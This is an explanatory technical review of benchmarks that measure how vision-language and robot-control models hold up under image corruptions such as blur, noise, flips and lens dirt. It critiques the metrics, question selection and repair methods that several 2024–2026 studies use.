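Suppose a question asks which animal is standing in the desert, and the options are a camel, a penguin, a seal and a polar bear. A model can pick the camel without any picture, so adding noise to the picture won't change its answer. A test full of such questions will make models look robust even if noise impairs their ability to recognize what is in a picture.

*VLM-RobustBench* deals with this by asking each question a second time with the picture removed. The difference in accuracy is the visual gain:

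visual gain = accuracy with the clean picture − accuracy with no picture

Relative corruption error is the share of that gain that a corruption takes away:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / visual gain × 100%

At 0% the corruption does no harm. At 100% the model does no better than it would with no picture at all.

The benchmark uses two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench covers everyday perception, and MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with ten options each. These are the results for one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B:

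| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the clean picture | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy with no picture | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Visual gain | 48.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Largest loss from any corruption | 26.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

The loss on MMMU-Pro is less than a third of the loss on MMBench, but it cancels the entire gain from seeing the image. Averages over nine models show the same effect. Mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on MMBench, about 17% of the gain from seeing the image, and by 5.5 points on MMMU-Pro, about 45% of the gain.

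Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance differences. The paper describes corruptions that exceed 100% as "truly adversarial", but in this example the corrupted score is only 0.3 points below the score with no picture, a difference of one or two questions in the 532-question MMMU-Pro sample. Averaged over all corruptions, Qwen3-VL-4B has a relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, which means it scored about half a point higher on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. Every comparison uses the same clean score, so a slightly unlucky run on the clean pictures would be enough to produce this gain.

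A model with a low relative corruption error can also have low accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, Molmo2-8B's relative corruption error averages 1.0%, compared with 5.2% for InternVL3.5-14B. But Molmo2-8B answers only about 31% of the corrupted questions correctly, while InternVL3.5-14B answers about 41%.

The score without a picture is also a slightly flawed baseline. A model may give no answer when the picture is missing, although it might guess when the picture is ruined. The missing answers would lower the baseline and inflate the visual gain.

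### 49 alterations in 133 settings

The 49 alterations in *VLM-RobustBench* make 133 settings, counting each severity (low, mid and high) separately. The version presented at ICML tested 15 models, including OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.4-mini. It found that low-severity glass blur lowered scores on MMBench by about 8 points on average, and that the worst resampling and geometric changes lowered scores by up to 34 points.

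An earlier version has the same headline results and gives more detail. Its main comparison covers nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 869 MMBench questions. The figures below are averages over those nine models, some of them calculated from the model-by-model results:

| Alteration | Setting | Points lost on MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, high | Scale 6 | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion, high | Strength 180 | 25.3 |
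| Vertical flip | | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion | | 10.1 |
| Shot noise, high | 5 | 8.5 |
| Glass blur, low | Blur width 0.5 | 8.1 |
| Horizontal flip | | 6.9 |
| Greyscale | | 3.2 |
| Darkening, high | 10% of the brightness kept | 1.6 |
| Gaussian noise, low | σ = 0.02 | Gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

The suite tests only weak Gaussian noise. The three levels are σ = 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, so even the strongest lies between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. At these levels, Gaussian noise is not among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models. The suite's shot noise is far stronger. If its setting is the number of photons at full brightness, as in ImageNet-C's code, the high level has ten times the energy of the strongest Gaussian noise at a mid-grey pixel. Shot noise lowered the InternVL and Gemma models' scores by more than 12 points. The paper concludes that these models usually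 tolerate noise well, but its Gaussian results support that only for weak noise.

An earlier study, *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models Across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations* (Verma, 2024), reached the opposite ranking. It compared changes such as added noise, blur and median filtering, and found that Gaussian noise did the most harm. The models have changed since then, but the choice and strength of the corruptions alone could reverse such a ranking.

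The low cost of darkening is easier to explain. Keeping 10% of the brightness makes a picture look almost black to a person, but it scales every pixel by the same factor. An eight-bit file still has about 26 levels left, enough to preserve most shapes. (The paper's appendix gives a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen models, which doesn't fit its own count of answers that went from right to wrong, about 3%. Glass blur cost those models 7.0 points, so the order is the same either way.)

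Glass blur is the main example in the paper's argument that how severe a corruption looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. Oddly, glass blur did more damage at the low level than at the high one.

| Models | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

ImageNet-C's glass blur both swaps and smooths pixels, but the paper lists only the smoothing width for its own version. If the swapping is the same at all three levels, the high level may smooth away more of the scrambling, so the picture labeled "low" would be the most scrambled. This is a guess, but it would explain the reversed order.

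As in ImageNet-C, nobody calibrated the severity levels of different corruptions against each other. The results show that one corruption's "low" can be worse than another's "high", so it makes sense to inspect corruptions one at a time.

The paper also counts how often a corruption does more harm at one severity level than at the next higher one. This happened for 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these reversals probably mean little, because 304 of the 378 combinations on MMBench lost no more than one point at the low level, or about nine questions, and differences of that size can easily reverse. The researchers argue that fixed random seeds rule out sampling error. Fixed seeds make the run repeatable, but a different sample of 869 questions could still give a different order.

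### Does the right answer survive?

Upsampling was the most harmful change on MMBench for all nine models, and it is the source of the 34-point figure. It is also the hardest to interpret, because enlarging a picture doesn't remove anything from it, and it's not obvious why that should do more harm than heavy noise.

The paper describes the operation only by its scale (1.5, 3 or 6) and the word "interpolation". The code may enlarge the picture and then crop it back to its original size, so that the models see 44% of the picture at the low level, 11% at the middle level and 3% at the high level. That would fit the average losses of 3, 16 and 31 points well. The code may instead shrink the picture and then enlarge it, which removes fine detail. But lost detail alone would hardly explain a loss of 31 points, because the suite's separate downsampling corruption reduces pictures to 15% of their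 size and lowers scores by only about 7 points. It is also possible that the enlarged picture exceeds a model's input limit and the model's own software handles it badly.

If the code crops the image, the object in the question is often missing, and then no model could answer. If the model's own resizing is at fault, a developer could fix it easily. Until someone checks the code, the 34 points are weak evidence that the models are fragile.

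Flips and inverted colours can change the correct answer to a question. A horizontal flip moves a cup from the left of a plate to the right, and inverting the colours turns a white dog black. *VLM-RobustBench* keeps the original answer in every case, so a model that correctly describes the altered picture is marked wrong. Strong shifts in hue can cause the same problem, and converting a picture to greyscale can make a question about colour unanswerable.

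Some of the loss is surely real, since a flip also mirrors or inverts any writing and puts familiar objects in unfamiliar positions. The published averages don't separate this from the loss on questions whose correct answers change when the image is flipped. A fairer version would drop those questions or give them new answers.

The results for elastic distortion and glass blur therefore best support the paper's summary that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", because both corruptions leave the objects in the picture. The researchers suggest that such changes disturb the models' image patches. They didn't test this explanation, and the high level of elastic distortion may have made some small text unreadable.

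### Thinking before answering

The earlier version also tested two Qwen models that reason at length before answering. On MMMU-Pro, the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on clean pictures and lost about half a point on average over the 133 settings. The reasoning version scored 50.0% and lost 3.8 points.

It still averaged about 46% on the altered pictures, so its larger loss doesn't make it the worse choice. It probably loses more because it gets more information from the picture to begin with. But its advantage disappeared under the strongest upsampling, where both versions scored between 26% and 27%. On MMBench, where the ordinary version already answered 90% of the questions correctly, the two versions' average losses were much closer (2.5 and 3.0 points).

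### Answers that change in both directions

A change in accuracy shows only the net effect of a corruption. If it makes 12 answers wrong and 5 others right, the score falls by only 7. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of change in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They tested 13 models on the 849 multiple-choice questions in their benchmark, Bench-C, using 19 corruptions at five severities.

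| Clean picture | Corrupted picture | Share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, but 16.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. About 23% of the initially right answers became wrong, and 10% of the initially wrong ones became right.

The second group may be largely due to chance. If a model abandons a wrong answer and picks at random among three others, it will be right a third of the time. This probably partly explains why mild corruption sometimes seems to raise a model's accuracy. Sui and colleagues also found that stronger corruption raised accuracy on questions the model had initially answered wrong while lowering it more on those it had answered right, which they interpret as instability.

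They then looked at the probability that each model gives to every option, since a model can become less sure of a right answer without any change in accuracy. Among answers that stayed right, the probability of the chosen option fell by about two percentage points on average, which is small compared with the drop in accuracy.

The questions in Bench-C are not typical, because Sui and colleagues picked them for being sensitive to corruption. They started with 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks and did the following:

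1. Three small models answered each question at all five severities of each corruption.
2. For each corruption, they measured how much the answers varied with a score G = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σπₖ²), where K is the number of options and πₖ is the share of the five answers that went to option k.
3. They averaged G over corruptions, and kept the 1,750 questions for which all three models showed some variation.
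4. They added a score for how unlike the others each question was, and kept the 849 questions with above-average totals.

With four options and the answers A, A, A, B and B, G is 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.64. G is 0 if all five answers are the same.

This selection raises the failure rate. If the 3,151 discarded questions had lost no accuracy, the average loss over the original 4,000 would have been about 1.5 points instead of 7.2. The true figure is presumably between the two, since larger models can fail on questions where the small ones were steady. Sui and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate how common failures are. The selection also shifted the mix towards charts, maps and web pages, where fine detail matters, so it may exaggerate the harm from blur in particular.

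The score also misses some failures because it compares the five corrupted answers only with each other, not with the clean answer. If a corruption turns a right answer into the same wrong answer at every severity, G is 0, so that failure doesn't count toward selecting the question.

Comparisons between models within Bench-C are still useful. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy (66.7%) and lost the most under corruption (11.5 points), but its corrupted accuracy of about 55% was still the highest of the 13 models.

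### Six question sets and an attempted repair

A result on one set of questions may depend on the questions. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, therefore built MMD-Bench by applying 16 corruptions at three severities to six existing question sets. They also used R-Bench-Dis, the degraded pictures from an independent benchmark called R-Bench. At the highest severity, and with R-Bench-Dis included, the average scores were:

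| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3 |
| Bagel, an open model | 59.9 |
| Bagel after CLEAR training | 65.3 |

(The paper's table gives 60.15 for Bagel, but its seven scores average 59.9.)

R-Bench-Dis alone measures only accuracy on corrupted images, so it doesn't separate robustness from general ability. R-Bench as a whole need not have this weakness, because Sui and colleagues report that it includes a measure that divides corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy, which requires clean images. Hao and colleagues compare results on clean and corrupted images for the six sets in MMD-Bench, but not for R-Bench-Dis.

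CLEAR is an attempt to make a model more robust by having it repair the picture first. Bagel can generate images as well as read them, but it doesn't use the first ability to help with the second. Hao and colleagues trained it in two stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on 24,000 examples. Where the original Bagel had answered correctly despite the damage, the example showed a direct answer. Where it had failed, the example showed the model generating a cleaner version of the picture and then answering.
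2. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model mainly for correct answers. The model no longer had to match the original clean picture.

The model keeps the generated version in its internal format, so it doesn't have to turn that version into pixels and read it again. After training, the model generated such a version for 5% of mildly damaged pictures and 36% of badly damaged ones.

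| | Clean | Highest severity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 66.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| Bagel after CLEAR training | 70.3 | 65.0 | 5.3 |

Training added 5.4 points on the damaged pictures and 3.4 on the clean ones, so more than half of the gain on damaged pictures looks like general improvement and about two points look like robustness. The training also used 16 corruption types at three severities, apparently the same ones as the test. The gain on R-Bench-Dis, from 61.6 to 67.1, is better evidence that the method also works on pictures its developers didn't make. Bagel scored 65.1 there when a separate restoration program processed the pictures first.

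One experiment suggests that the generated picture matters. Hao and colleagues kept the trained model's reasoning format but replaced the generated content with an encoding of the damaged picture, and the average score fell from 65.0 to 62.1. Reasoning in words alone barely helped the original Bagel, which scored 60.0 that way. If blur has wiped out the number on a bus, neither longer reasoning nor a generated picture can truly recover it, and the generated picture might show a plausible but wrong number. Anyone using such a model to read text or medical images would want to know how often that happens.

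### Difficult scenes for robots

Robots have to cope with glass, glare, clutter and odd camera angles, but most corruption suites include none of these. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,200 questions on such scenes, covering difficulties with materials (such as transparent or mirror-like objects), viewpoint, lighting, and geometry (such as objects that overlap or lie in a pile). The pictures include images from existing datasets, new photographs, and edited versions of easier pictures. The models answer multiple-choice questions or mark a place in the picture, but they don't control a robot.

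The best of 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini-3.1 scored 44.8%. These two are the only full-sized proprietary models from 2026 in any of the studies in this section, and both companies have since released newer ones. The other proprietary models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, are smaller or older. Bench-C's main results include no proprietary models because its method needs the probability of each option.

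GPT-5.5 scored lower than an open model with 35 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that it sees worse. Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 64 tokens, which leaves almost no room for a model that works better when it reasons first. Half of the score for marking places comes from drawing a box that overlaps the correct one by at least 95%. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide, a box of the same size fails if it is three pixels too far to one side. GPT-5.5 had the best score of all 16 models on spatial questions (80.3%) and the worst on questions about the state of an object (38.9%), which suggests that the format of the test affected its results.

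The overall scores also don't show how much the difficult conditions cost, because most of the questions have no easy counterpart. For a subset of edited pictures, Wu and colleagues asked the same question before and after the edit:

| Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% |

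InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 scored almost as well on the edited pictures as on the originals, but only because they could hardly answer the questions on the originals. The three Qwen families lost between 15 and 24 points, and even the newest did worse on the edited pictures than the oldest did on the originals.

Objects in piles were among the hardest cases, with no model scoring above 28.3%. But the categories contain different mixtures of tasks. If most questions about piles ask for a precise box, the strict scoring could account for much of the difficulty.

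Wu and colleagues tried a repair method broadly similar to CLEAR. One model identifies the main problem with the picture, such as being too dark, an image-editing model corrects it, and the first model answers using both the original and the edited picture. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 43.2% to 49.0%, about the same as the version twice its size. It still scored 48.9% when given only the edited picture.

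### When the model moves the arm

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, and outputs movements for a robot. It makes many decisions during a task, so small errors can add up. Suppose a task takes 100 decisions and any bad one ruins it. If each decision is good 99.9% of the time, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. If each is good 99% of the time, the task succeeds only about 37% of the time. This example overstates the problem, because real robots can often recover from a poor movement, but it shows why a corruption that barely affects single answers might still matter for a robot.

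Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, tested five such models in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks. Each model attempted every task 50 times in each condition. The corruptions were those of ImageNet-C, including the four extra ones, at severities 3 to 5. (Three of the task sets left out glass blur because it was too slow to compute.) The table averages the success rates over the four task sets and all the corruptions:

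| Model | Parameters | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 70% | 30% | 19% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 96% | 86% | 75% | 59% |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 97% | 87% | 79% | 63% |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.5 billion | 96% | 77% | 58% | 40% |
| StableVLA | 0.5 billion | 97% | 89% | 81% | 67% |

Four of the models are almost tied on clean pictures, but at severity 5 their scores range from 40% to 67%, so the clean scores alone would not help a developer choose between them. Performance usually fell more on longer tasks, which is consistent with the argument about accumulating errors. At severity 5, VLA-Adapter succeeded in 58.5% of attempts at the spatial relations tasks and 26.2% of attempts at the long tasks.

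StableVLA is VLA-Adapter with one part replaced. In both, an image network turns the picture into a grid of features, and a small connecting network passes them on to the language model. Fu and colleagues found that the features changed most under corruption in this connecting part. Their replacement works roughly like this:

1. Measure how strongly each pair of feature channels varies together across the picture.
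2. Turn each measurement into a weight between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function.
3. Recombine the features using these weights, and add the result to the output of an ordinary connecting network, which preserves fine detail.

The idea is that noise in one channel is unrelated to the objects in the others, so a noisy channel should get a weight close to zero. But the sigmoid of zero is one half, so a channel that is unrelated to the others would keep a weight of 0.5. The design may still favour related channels, and it clearly helped in LIBERO, but the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

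The improvement also did not carry over fully to CALVIN, another simulator, where a model tries to complete five tasks in a row. At severity 5, StableVLA completed 1.51 tasks on average and VLA-Adapter 1.44, compared with 4.17 and 4.14 on clean pictures. Fu and colleagues trained StableVLA without corruptions, apart from cropping and mild colour changes. The colour changes resemble some of the test's brightness and contrast corruptions, so those parts of the test were not entirely new to the model.

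They also tried three of the models on a real two-armed robot, with four tasks such as pouring water and packing a doll into a box. They added Gaussian noise or defocus blur to the camera pictures by software. For the other two conditions, they put oil or a plastic cover on the lens. The paper lists the loss for each task. Subtracting the losses from the clean scores and averaging over the tasks gives the success rates:

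| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Oil | Plastic cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.5% | 20.8% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 57.5% | 7.6% | 23.3% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| StableVLA | 60.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise that StableVLA's success rate fell the least, which is true in every column. But π0.5 still succeeded more often with blur, oil or a plastic cover, because it started from a much higher success rate. StableVLA did better only in Gaussian noise. Each model had just ten attempts per task in each condition, or 40 attempts behind each figure for oil and the cover, so a gap of 5 or 12 points there could easily be chance. StableVLA's lead over VLA-Adapter is more convincing, since the two had nearly the same clean score.

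Gaussian noise was the most harmful of the four conditions for all three models, even though the noise was at severities 2 to 4 and the blur at 3 to 5. Fu and colleagues left out stronger noise because every model had failed badly with it in early trials. On ImageNet-C's scale, severities 2 to 4 correspond to σ between 0.12 and 0.26. *VLM-RobustBench* went no higher than 0.10, so its finding that Gaussian noise was harmless is compatible with the severe failures here. Oil on the lens, the most realistic of the four conditions, did the least damage to π0.5, VLA-Adapter and StableVLA. A robot that fails in simulated noise may therefore still work with a dirty lens, but only a test with a real dirty lens can show whether it does.
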